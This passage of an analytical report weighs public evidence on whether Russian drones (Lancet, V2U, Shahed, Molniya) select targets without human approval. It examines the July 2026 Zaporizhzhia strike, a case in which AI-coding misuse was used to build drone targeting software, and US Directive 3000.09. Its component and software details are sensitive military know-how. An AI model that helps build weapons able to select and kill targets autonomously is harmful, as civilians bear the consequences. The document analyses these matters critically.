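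Other officials have been more cautious about timing. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) in April that AI was essential to Ukraine's survival, but that full integration across the battlefield might still be several years away. In September, Gwara Media (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, had said Russia was ahead of Ukraine in using drones with AI. An adviser seeking more money for Ukrainian drones has some reason to say this, but it would be a strange remark if Ukraine were already sending out large numbers of drones that choose their own targets.

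Fedorov's plans always had opponents within the Ukrainian state, including experienced generals who called his ideas fanciful or naïve. Zelenskyy later dismissed the top general who had feuded with Fedorov, but Fedorov did not get his post back. He told Kramer that his departure could slow the change but not stop it. In August, after Fedorov had left, the ministry said that a person always makes the final decision to strike. It may have been changing course, or it may have been describing the rule for ordinary units and leaving out the tests.

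## What captured Russian drones show

Ukraine publishes far more about the Russian drones it shoots down than about its own tests. People outside the Ukrainian military can check part of this evidence, for example by comparing a photograph of a captured circuit board with the same product on sale, but it is much harder to check what the board was doing in flight. The Lancet's strike videos and the published parts of the modified Shahed don't support all the claims made about those drones' autonomy. The evidence for autonomy in the V2U is stronger but still incomplete.

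### The Lancet's advertised recognition

ZALA Aero, a company with ties to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet, the Russian loitering munition seen hitting a pile of debris in January 2024. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in 2026, found that ZALA advertises better target recognition and resistance to jamming without naming the software or saying how autonomous it is. A modernised Lancet can reportedly aim at a vulnerable point on a vehicle, but an operator could still be choosing the vehicle.

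ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. CSIS at first treats such reports as signs of a shift towards "supervised autonomy", then reports that Ukrainian technical specialists doubted this. They had studied footage of a strike on a sea drone and thought the flight path looked like that of a weapon that a person had steered to the end. The flight path doesn't prove that a person was steering, since good tracking software might produce a similar one, but it is at least evidence about a particular attack.

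A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI guidance feature called "Ira" during the final approach of an attack, and that it then "takes over and does the job". CSIS links Ira to IRRA, the software that ZALA's civilian drones use to mark fire hotspots and faults in energy infrastructure. The similar names make the link plausible, but CSIS does not describe comparing the code.

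According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone usually sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. The Institute for the Study of War noted that footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers but not attacking camouflaged targets. It also noted that Western experts doubted in early 2024 that Lancets could reliably recognise objects. An operator ordinarily chooses the target, but Russia reportedly launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025 alone, so a few exceptions could have gone unnoticed.

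### The V2U in the summer of 2025

The V2U is a propeller-driven aircraft with a wingspan of 1.2 metres and a warhead of about three kilograms. Russia may have been using it since February 2025. In May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who later became an adviser to Zelenskyy, reported 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency published its findings on the V2U, a Russian drone, on 9 June. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the agency called the drone's key feature "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets". The agency found a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact processor module that can run neural networks. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation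 unreliable.

The agency also found a modem for the mobile phone network, with a Ukrainian SIM card. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) explains that an operator could use the modem to fly the V2U by video. The drone, which supposedly chose its own targets, therefore carried the equipment a person would need to choose them. The agency published only evidence from the drone's parts, though it may have had better evidence.

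In the Calibre Defence analysis, Sam Cranny-Evans found the autonomous targeting hard to assess because it was unclear what the Russians had trained the software to engage. He thought the software could quite easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. But both armies also drive to the front in civilian vehicles, and a drone would have trouble identifying those as military unless its camera picked up uniformed soldiers getting in.

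Two Euromaidan Press articles were more certain. *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* inferred from the drone's computer and processor that it could engage targets "without human intervention". *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* described it as able to attack without any connection to an operator. Both may have been right about the capability, but the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that summer still carried modems.

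Beskrestnov reported on 24 May that, in what became the best-known V2U attack, seven drones circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people at a market. CSIS writes that the drones abandoned a planned mission after detecting the crowd, and treats this as evidence that they made decisions as a group. It doesn't explain how anyone knew what the planned mission was. Witnesses on the ground could not have told whether the drones were deciding as a group, being directed by operators over the phone network, or following a programmed holding pattern and then selecting targets automatically.

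CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by the coloured markings on their wings, though it says this cannot be confirmed. If they do, this would help them keep formation, which is a separate function from choosing a target.

### A modem disappears and comes back

Stronger evidence came in September 2025, when Beskrestnov said that at least three V2Us had turned up without the modem that earlier ones carried under a cover on top. According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, he concluded that the V2U now navigated and attacked by itself. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in October and November also had no modem or other external communication system. It judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, though elsewhere in the paper it says so without the "likely".

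Several wrecks had no modem, which suggests a deliberate change rather than a fault or a part lost in the crash. Without a modem, nobody could have approved or cancelled these drones' attacks after launch, although a crew could have loaded coordinates or a picture of a building beforehand. The V2U would need its camera and computer even to reach a preloaded target, because it has to navigate without reliable satellite positioning.

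Gwara Media reported that Russia used V2Us to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Petrol stations do not move, so a crew could have picked them from a map. If a V2U without a modem hit a moving truck, it would be much harder to argue that a person had chosen the truck before launch.

CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. The boxes could help an operator if the drone has a video link, but on an armed drone without one, the most plausible reason to look for vehicles is to attack them. CSIS's cautious conclusion is therefore reasonable for at least some V2Us, even though no published flight record shows the software selecting a target that the drone then hit.

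By early 2026, at least one V2U had a radio again. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) shows a modem, photographed in February, that can carry commands in real time and relay signals for other drones. Russia may be using V2Us with and without modems at the same time, or fitting a modem when a crew wants video. Another version is an unarmed reconnaissance drone that lands by parachute. Investigators therefore cannot tell from the name "V2U" alone whether an operator could have taken part in an attack. They have to examine the particular drone, and a successful strike may leave little of it.

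### Shaheds with a camera and a computer

On 19 June 2025, Beskrestnov released photographs of a modified Shahed-136. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reported that the drone had a camera, a Jetson Orin and a radio modem that let operators steer it by hand from up to 150 kilometres away. Relay aircraft might have extended that range.

Polkovnyk HSH, a Telegram channel with military connections, thought the computer guided the final dive. This fits with the modem, since an operator could choose the target on the video and leave the dive to the software. A person could pilot this weapon, even though it carried the same type of board that people cited as evidence of the V2U's independence.

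A Ukrainian military official nevertheless described one version, the MS001, as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukrainian military intelligence was more cautious about an upgraded Shahed with a Jetson computer, which is only "believed" to allow target recognition and terminal guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. That drone also had a device that converted the camera's analogue picture into high-definition digital video, which could have gone to recognition software, an operator's screen, or both.

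Several later Russian designs gave operators more control. In August 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described a delta-winged drone whose camera and two mobile-network modems let an operator guide it to its target by video (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia deploys new LTE-enabled drone to war zone* (2025)). IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reported in July 2026 that operators could redirect a Geran-2, the Russian-built Shahed, to a moving target. A variant called the Geran Seeker had a cheap hobby computer that let an operator lock onto a target such as a locomotive.

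In an interview published in September 2026, Beskrestnov said it was "a question of time" before Shaheds began using neural networks to identify targets. He had made the same prediction in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, after Russia put a system like the V2U's on the Molniya, a cheap attack drone. He had published the photographs of the Shahed's Jetson more than a year before the September interview, so he evidently did not think the board proved that Shaheds were already choosing targets.

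### What the board proves

The Jetson Orin is an ordinary commercial product. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the computers to "students, developers, and startups", that they are not designed for military purposes and that they are not available in Russia. Calibre Defence notes that the drone makers Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers. Finding one in a wreck shows that the drone could have run recognition software on live video, but not which program was loaded, whether the crew had enabled it, or whether it affected the attack.

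The board could have been working out the drone's position from stored images, following a truck that an operator had marked, drawing boxes around possible targets for an operator to assess, or selecting a truck by itself. A crew could load software for all of these tasks onto the same board.

Such a powerful board is a modest clue that the drone was designed to find targets without an operator. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026) points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were matching terrain with stored images in the 1980s. Today, a computer the size of a credit card can handle visual navigation or follow a marked target. A Jetson Orin can also detect and classify possible targets, so a designer who pays for one may well want that function. But engineers also buy more computing power than they need, and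 recognition may also help an operator.

The Ukrainian organisations Molfar and AIN argue that once a drone can recognise targets and attack them with an operator's approval, removing the approval step requires no new technology. They are probably right, though that doesn't mean the drone would work reliably without it.

### Programs, pictures and logs

A drone's stored data can reveal more than its circuit boards do. Beskrestnov said that most of the data he had opened from downed Russian drones was encrypted, but he could read the names of some objects the software was trained to recognise, including "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive". The Russian state outlet RT quoted him in *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* ("Russia has used such technologies for a long time", 2026). Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported readable recognition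 code in the wreck of a Molniya drone.

A list of names shows which objects the software can label, but some of those objects may not be targets. Beskrestnov described a drone that finds a railway, follows it until it meets a train, and attacks the locomotive, so the railway serves as a guide to the target. A "car" might be something to attack or avoid. To learn how the drone uses the labels, an investigator would also need its firmware (the software built into its electronics) and the programs that act on the labels. These could show whether the drone sends an operator a picture with the target marked and waits for approval, or passes the target straight to the autopilot. The settings could show whether the crew had switched off operator approval for that flight.

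Pictures stored on a captured drone can help distinguish navigation from targeting. Overlapping aerial images of a route suggest the drone used them to find its way, while several views of one building suggest a person chose it as the target in advance. Video from the drone's camera might show what it passed over before it dived.

The amount of storage is less informative. Beskrestnov said that drives on the V2U had grown from 128 gigabytes to between two and four terabytes. Detailed maps or recorded video would explain the extra space better than growing neural networks, the explanation he gave. A YOLOv5 network takes up a few hundred megabytes at most, so even the old drive could have held hundreds of them.

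A flight log could show whether a drone attacked on its own or an operator sent a command before it dived. But a drone that hits its target will often destroy its log. Investigators are more likely to recover storage from drones that missed, failed to explode or were shot down, so they may learn how an attack was supposed to end but be unable to show that any attack ended that way. CSIS refers to recovered V2U software, including signs of a planned cargo version, but cites no log of a strike.

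### Who holds the wreckage

Almost all this evidence comes from Ukraine's military, its intelligence agency or Beskrestnov. They have access to the wrecks and decide what to publish, and an alarming account can help Ukraine obtain air defences and tighter export controls. The intelligence agency publishes its parts lists on a website called War&Sanctions, under "Foreign Components in Weapons", so it has a particular reason to emphasise Chinese computers and American processors.

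Ukraine also has reasons to withhold its best evidence. If its engineers had learned how to fool the V2U's software, publishing the details would help Russia fix it. So the lack of a public log is only weak evidence that no log exists.

Claims about a drone's parts deserve more trust than claims about what it can do, because outsiders can check which parts it contains. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive, has photographs of a radio module from a Gerbera, another Russian drone. The module is labeled as an industrial modem for fixed locations, but Ukrainian military sources identified it as a more capable module for networks of moving devices. Outsiders can check this by comparing the photographs with the manufacturer's product. Identifications of parts can still conflict. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U's minicomputer a Leetop A203, whereas CSIS calls the board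 an A603. They may have examined different drones, or one of them may have made a mistake, but a clear photograph could show which.

RT and the Ukrainian report *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* both repeated Beskrestnov's view that Russia was ahead. They took it from the same interview with DOU, a Ukrainian technology site, so they don't independently confirm it. Russia also has little reason to correct an exaggeration that makes its weapons look better.

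### Code that Russian developers wrote with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence of what some Russian developers want. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, found that a small team in Russia had used its coding tool to build software for a swarm of single-use attack drones. The work began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic thinks the team were probably freelancers, not a state organisation. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

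The developers trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage and divided its targets into "enemy" and "friendly". According to Anthropic, the design allowed the onboard software to select targets, including a class called "person", and order detonation without human approval. The strike point in the demonstration was in Ukraine's Donetsk region. The developers' purpose is clear from their code, whereas it can't be determined from a captured Jetson computer.

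The developers tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned their accounts and did not report any flight or attack using the system. The finding is good evidence that they were trying to build an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't show that Russia has used one. Anthropic did not publish the full conversations, so outsiders have to rely on its summary. The company has some interest in showing that it catches misuse, though admitting that its product helped write weapons software is bad publicity.

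The same report describes a Russian espionage group that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Copying a vision system could save Russian engineers a lot of work on navigation, terminal guidance or target selection. Nobody seems to have publicly matched the stolen software, or the freelancers' code, to a captured drone.

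## The Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a nearby building and exploded. The blast killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, *The New York Times* reported that nobody had been steering the drone. According to Meduza's summary, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They said that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then picked an object there to attack, probably the propane tanks.

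The strike is much better documented than the Kargu-2's attacks in Libya or the test near Chasiv Yar. Its date, place and victims are known, and reporters have photographed the computers of two similar drones. There is good evidence that no operator was in control at the end of the flight, but weaker evidence that the software chose a target.

### Where the drone hit

The first reports that day, such as KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), listed one dead and ten injured. Головне в Україні reported that by evening the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. A third victim died later.

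Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor, said that the drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, according to Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. According to DroneXL's August account, however, *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there.

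Both accounts may describe the same explosion. A blast at a wall beside the station could have damaged cars on the forecourt, and the governor, speaking within hours, might not have known exactly where the drone hit. But the drone was flying in a group of about six, and the emergency service first reported "strikes", plural. One drone could have hit the station and another the wall. Investigators would then have had to work out which fragments came from which drone.

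Because the drone crashed on the way, its point of impact does not show what it was aiming at. The claim that it was aiming at propane tanks is an inference from what the software could recognise. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* later stated this as fact. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drone itself as selecting and striking the station, although the Ukrainian investigators said that people had selected the station and that the drone had missed it.

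### The Molniya tests from May to July

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. According to DroneXL's account of the *Times* article, Russia began test flights of an AI-guided version in May 2026, after several months of similar tests with the V2U. In some of the V2U flights, a person had picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch. A single test programme included both terminal guidance and attempts at automatic target selection, so investigators can't assume every drone in it worked the same way.

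Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article names the interceptor's brand twice in its opening paragraph and reads like the manufacturer's press release, but some of its details are useful. Russia typically launched up to ten of these Molniyas at various times of day, and preliminary information suggested that its 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade operated them.

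On 1 July, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. He had seen the same arrangement in the V2U and called its appearance on the Molniya a bad sign. According to InternetUA's account of his post, he expected navigation, target search and attack to become fully autonomous. He did not say that this drone had found its own target.

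Two days later, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia and warned that a drone detector "no longer saves you", as DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026) reported. These detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so they give no warning of a drone that doesn't transmit. Zakharchenko's Kyiv Post article, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026), also emphasised the loss of early warning. The fatal strike came three days after Beskrestnov's warning.

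DroneXL reported that Regina Kharchenko, Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. УНН reported one death at a station on 9 July, which together with the three on 6 July would account for all four. Kharchenko's figure does not separate strikes by piloted drones from strikes by drones without an operator. The city is only about 14 kilometres from the front, so piloted drones may well have carried out many of them.

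### What investigators found, and in which drone

Ukrainian investigators cited six pieces of evidence for autonomy.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody could steer the drone by radio or call off its attack | How it found its target |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | The drones were not sending video to anyone during the flight | Whether they were following a stored route or choosing targets |
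| A video camera | The software had live pictures to work with | Whether it used them for navigation, targeting or both |
| A Jetson Orin computer | The drone could have run recognition software | Which programs were running |
| Unencrypted images of terrain | The drone could follow a planned route without satellite navigation | What it did on arrival |
| Code showing the types of target it was trained on | Developers intended the software to recognise and attack certain objects | Whether it did so on 6 July, and whether a person had already picked the object |

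The missing antenna and the radio silence are stronger evidence together than separately. A drone that transmits nothing could still receive commands, but it would need an antenna to do so, and its operator would have no live picture. A fibre-optic cable would let an operator fly a silent drone with no antenna, but several of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and an examiner would hardly have overlooked a spool of cable in one of them. These drones therefore very likely had no operator during the final approach.

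It is less clear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Ukrainian officials showed *Times* reporters the wreckage of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *Times* article.

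Accounts differ on what that wreckage contained. According to DroneXL, the wreckage from 6 July and from other attacks contained Jetsons and no antennas. Gizmodo also reports that officials recovered an Nvidia computer from the fatal drone's debris. But The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says that the Jetsons came from the wreckage of other drones. Meduza refers to the unencrypted computer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the fatal drone or any of several others. All four outlets were retelling the same *Times* article, so agreement between two of them does not confirm a detail.

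The radio silence is the best evidence about the fatal drone itself, because it concerns the group that drone was flying in and does not depend on any part surviving the explosion. Most of the other evidence is hard to recover from an exploded drone. Examiners can see that an intact Molniya has no antenna, but if they have only fragments, the antenna may have been destroyed or lost. A computer mounted near a warhead may be too badly damaged to read. The terrain images and code could have come from the fatal drone, but a Molniya that failed to explode would be a more likely source.

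If they came from another Molniya, then the investigators inferred that the fatal drone of 6 July carried the same software. That is a reasonable inference, because the two drones were the same model and attacked the same city within a few weeks. But developers often change software between test flights, and Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the *Times* that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so they could fix them. The fatal drone may have had a different version, or the same version with different settings.

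Everyone who examined the wreckage or described the radio silence was on the Ukrainian side. The only outside check came when the *Times* sent its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin. That establishes what hardware was in the two drones the reporters saw, but the only evidence of what the code does is the Ukrainian experts' account. They could let outsiders check that account by publishing the list of target types or a sample of the code.

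### Could the drone have flown to a stored location?

A simpler explanation is that a crew picked the station from a map, loaded pictures of the ground along the route, and sent the drone to a fixed point, so the software did not select the target. The drone would have compared its camera's view with the stored pictures until it arrived, then dived. It would have needed no antenna and sent no signals. It would have carried a camera, a capable computer and images of terrain, all of which investigators reported. The crash is also consistent with this explanation, since a drone following a planned route could easily hit an apartment building if its position or height were slightly wrong.

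DroneXL accepts that a missing antenna would not rule out a drone flying to programmed coordinates, but argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. That is true if the drone relies on satellite positioning, but one that navigates by camera under jamming could use a Jetson to match live video against stored terrain, which is how DroneXL itself describes the V2U's Jetson.

Only the code is evidence against this explanation. A drone that flies to a point and dives does not need to recognise propane tanks, yet the Ukrainian experts say somebody had trained this software to recognise and attack particular kinds of object. According to dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*, the target templates included propane tanks. Beskrestnov has found similar labels in other Russian drones.

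The code is good evidence of what the developers wanted the drone to do, but DroneXL goes too far in calling it proof of what the hardware was doing. Only a log or recording from the flight could show that the recognition software was on and had detected something before the drone hit the wall.

A third possibility lies between these two explanations. A crew could have picked one tank from a satellite photograph of the station and used the software only to find that tank again at the end of the flight. Navigation by camera can leave a drone slightly off course, and recognising the tank would correct the error. The code could look much the same in this case, but a person would have chosen the tank as well as the station.

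Local air defence officials told the *Times* that the autonomous tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Pumps and propane tanks look similar from one station to the next, but a recruitment office can look like any other office building, so it is a poor target for a drone that searches for a type of object. The software would probably need the office's location or pictures of it. The developers may therefore have used stored locations for some targets and object recognition for others. Vadym Kushnikov, who works at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "preprogrammed" and said that simulations had taught it to look for particular objects, a description that covers both methods.

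Ukrainian investigators may be able to narrow this down without a flight log, because Russia has attacked so many stations. They could compare the places hit by Molniyas without antennas against satellite photographs that the crews might have used. If several drones hit tanks or pumps that had moved since the latest photograph, the crews could not have entered those positions in advance, so the software must have found the objects itself. Hits on tanks that had stood in the same place for years would be much less informative.

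If the experts have described the code correctly, the attack probably involved object recognition. It is still unclear whether the software had more than one tank to choose from, and whether a person had already chosen one.

### People chose the station, software chose the tank

Even if the investigators are right on every point, it is debatable whether this was an autonomous engagement. The answer depends on whether the target was the station, which people had selected, or whatever the software selected inside it.

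One view is that the target was the station and the tank was only an aim point. A modernised Lancet can reportedly aim at a vulnerable part of a vehicle, but that does not mean it chose the vehicle. The propane tanks are likewise the vulnerable part of a petrol station, and a crew that wanted to destroy the station would presumably have accepted a hit on any of them.

On the other view, the tank was a target in its own right, because the software compared the objects in front of the camera with a target profile and attacked one that no person had assessed. The choice of object could decide who is killed, since one tank may stand behind a fence at the edge of the forecourt while a family sits in a car beside a pump. A crew that picked the station from a map could not have known who would be there.

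The first view is more persuasive if the software could attack only within the station. People decided to send an explosive drone to a working petrol station in a city, which endangered everyone there whichever tank it hit. But the terrain images may only have guided the drone to the right neighbourhood. If it would then have attacked any propane tank in view, even one behind a restaurant across the road, the crew had chosen an area and a type of target, as a Harpy's crew does. The August reports do not give the size of the area the software could search.

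The existing definitions also leave unclear whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's definition, it probably would if the software had picked the tank, but not if a person had. The UN experts' draft of June 2026 would exclude it if the tanks at one named station are a specific group of targets, but not if they are only a category, and "propane tanks at this station" partly fits both descriptions.

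On either view, the software did not select the three people who died. The drone killed them because it failed to navigate around a building. An operator with working video might have steered past the building, or seen people by the wall and turned away. The operator might also have gone ahead, since the strikes on petrol stations suggest little concern for civilians. The lack of an operator may therefore have contributed more to these deaths than the software's choice of a tank, and the same thing could have happened with a drone that had no recognition software.

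In Zaporizhzhia, people had already decided that petrol stations were targets, and they trained the software and chose the destination accordingly. Local air defence officials said they did not know why Russia had chosen those targets. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the legality of the attack depends first on what the people who picked it knew and intended. Minaiev warned the *Times* of a trend that may be real: "In a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie." Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites analysts who were worried about leaving machines to determine what counts as a legitimate target.

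### Bondar's assessment and the Russian response

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider. Her claim does not cover soldiers, so it is compatible with Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Chasiv Yar. It also allows for earlier deaths that nobody documented. V2Us without modems had been attacking since at least September 2025, and one could have killed people without anyone learning how it had found them.

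Semafor reported more broadly that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, leaving out the words "civilian" and "documented". Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false, because Russian landmines have killed people for years without anyone approving each explosion.

According to The Insider, Bondar referred to a drone "using an autonomous system". This leaves open whether picking a tank inside a chosen station is enough to make an attack autonomous. Her 2025 study sets a high standard for autonomy, and a drone that could not get past an apartment building would be a poor example of it. With the word "preprogrammed", Kushnikov focuses more on the people who prepared the drone than Minaiev's warning does. This is more a difference of emphasis than an open disagreement, since Kushnikov also described a weapon that hunts for objects.

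Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike by late August, according to Gizmodo, so there was no official account of how the drone worked or why a crew had sent it to a petrol station. An admission would have been awkward because Russia would have had to explain the choice of target as well as the software.

Some Russian media had publicised the drone before it killed anyone in Zaporizhzhia. On 1 July, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported in its headline that a Russian Molniya had attacked a target without a pilot. Life.ru, which receives funding from Russia's digital ministry, presented the same attack as an achievement of the Russian defence industry in *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026). Neither article is independent confirmation, because both repeated Beskrestnov's post.

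## What United States policy permits and what is known of practice

The United States has published a detailed rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but has not said which weapons, if any, it has approved under it. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is 24 pages long. President Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

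The 2023 US directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although officials often say that US policy keeps a human in the loop. The directive sets out how a weapon that attacks without such approval can enter service.

### Two definitions that can fit the same drone

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it when it came out, used "a human operator". Dropping "human" probably made little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

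A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single target or a specific group of targets, but not a whole class. The chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction in September 2026. The weapon's software may find, identify and track possible targets and steer the final approach, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen would fit this definition.

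Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, munitions that lock on only after launch would also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target. For these borderline cases, the directive relies on the crew's procedures rather than on the software.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. A drone with an approval step that the crew can switch off could fit both definitions. The directive requires senior approval for weapons with both modes, but its flow chart exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. The department could therefore buy a drone capable of autonomous engagement, declare that crews will always leave the approval step on, and skip the senior review. Just Security, a US law and policy site, reported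 in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

### Judgment does not have to mean approval

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", though some of its other requirements give an idea of what the department meant. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

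A commander could meet this standard before launch by deciding that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships and sending a drone to attack any ship it finds there in the next two hours. Nobody would assess the particular ship. Senior officials might consider that appropriate at sea but not on a road with civilian traffic. Such flexible wording is defensible because a gun defending a ship may have only seconds to fire, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging a weapon.

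In June 2026, a Defense Department official gave a much firmer account of the policy, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not contain the words "in the loop". The official may have meant that a person activates the weapon and is responsible for the result, which would also be true of a Harpy. If the official meant that a person approves every strike, the statement is wrong about the rule, though it could still be accurate about what US forces do.

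Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that a human in the loop is not the department's policy, and that the actual wording implies something more like supervision. Even supervision may be too strong a reading, because the directive treats supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon and requires supervision only for certain exemptions. Senior officials could approve a weapon that nobody watches after launch.

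Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A few weeks later, Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the directive did not forbid deployment either.

### Which weapons need senior approval

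An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If developers later substantially change the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment, the weapon needs a new review.

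For some familiar kinds of weapon, the 2023 text seems to give these results:

| Intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone locks on to a truck that an operator chose | Not required, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| A drone searches a road and attacks any military truck it recognises | Required |
| A munition attacks any radar that transmits in certain bands, as a Harpy does | Required |
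| A supervised gun shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | Not required, because of an exemption for defence |
| A supervised weapon protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | Not required, because of a similar exemption |
| A device disables enemy equipment without lethal or physical force | Not required |
| A mine explodes when a vehicle passes | The directive does not cover mines |

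The exemptions for defence apply only if an operator can intervene and the targets are equipment, not people. Under these exemptions, a US base under attack by dozens of drones could let software choose the targets and launch every interceptor, with one operator watching and ready to stop it. Ukraine's reported ban on automating the last step would forbid that.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is also loosely worded. For bases and crewed ships, the directive limits the exemption to intercepting attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers, but it sets no such limit for uncrewed vehicles. A lawyer could try to stretch it to cover a supervised munition that destroys air defence radars so that other drones can fly past safely. Nothing public suggests anyone has done so.

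In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The requirements for human judgment and compliance with the law of war still apply. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require the department to announce it.

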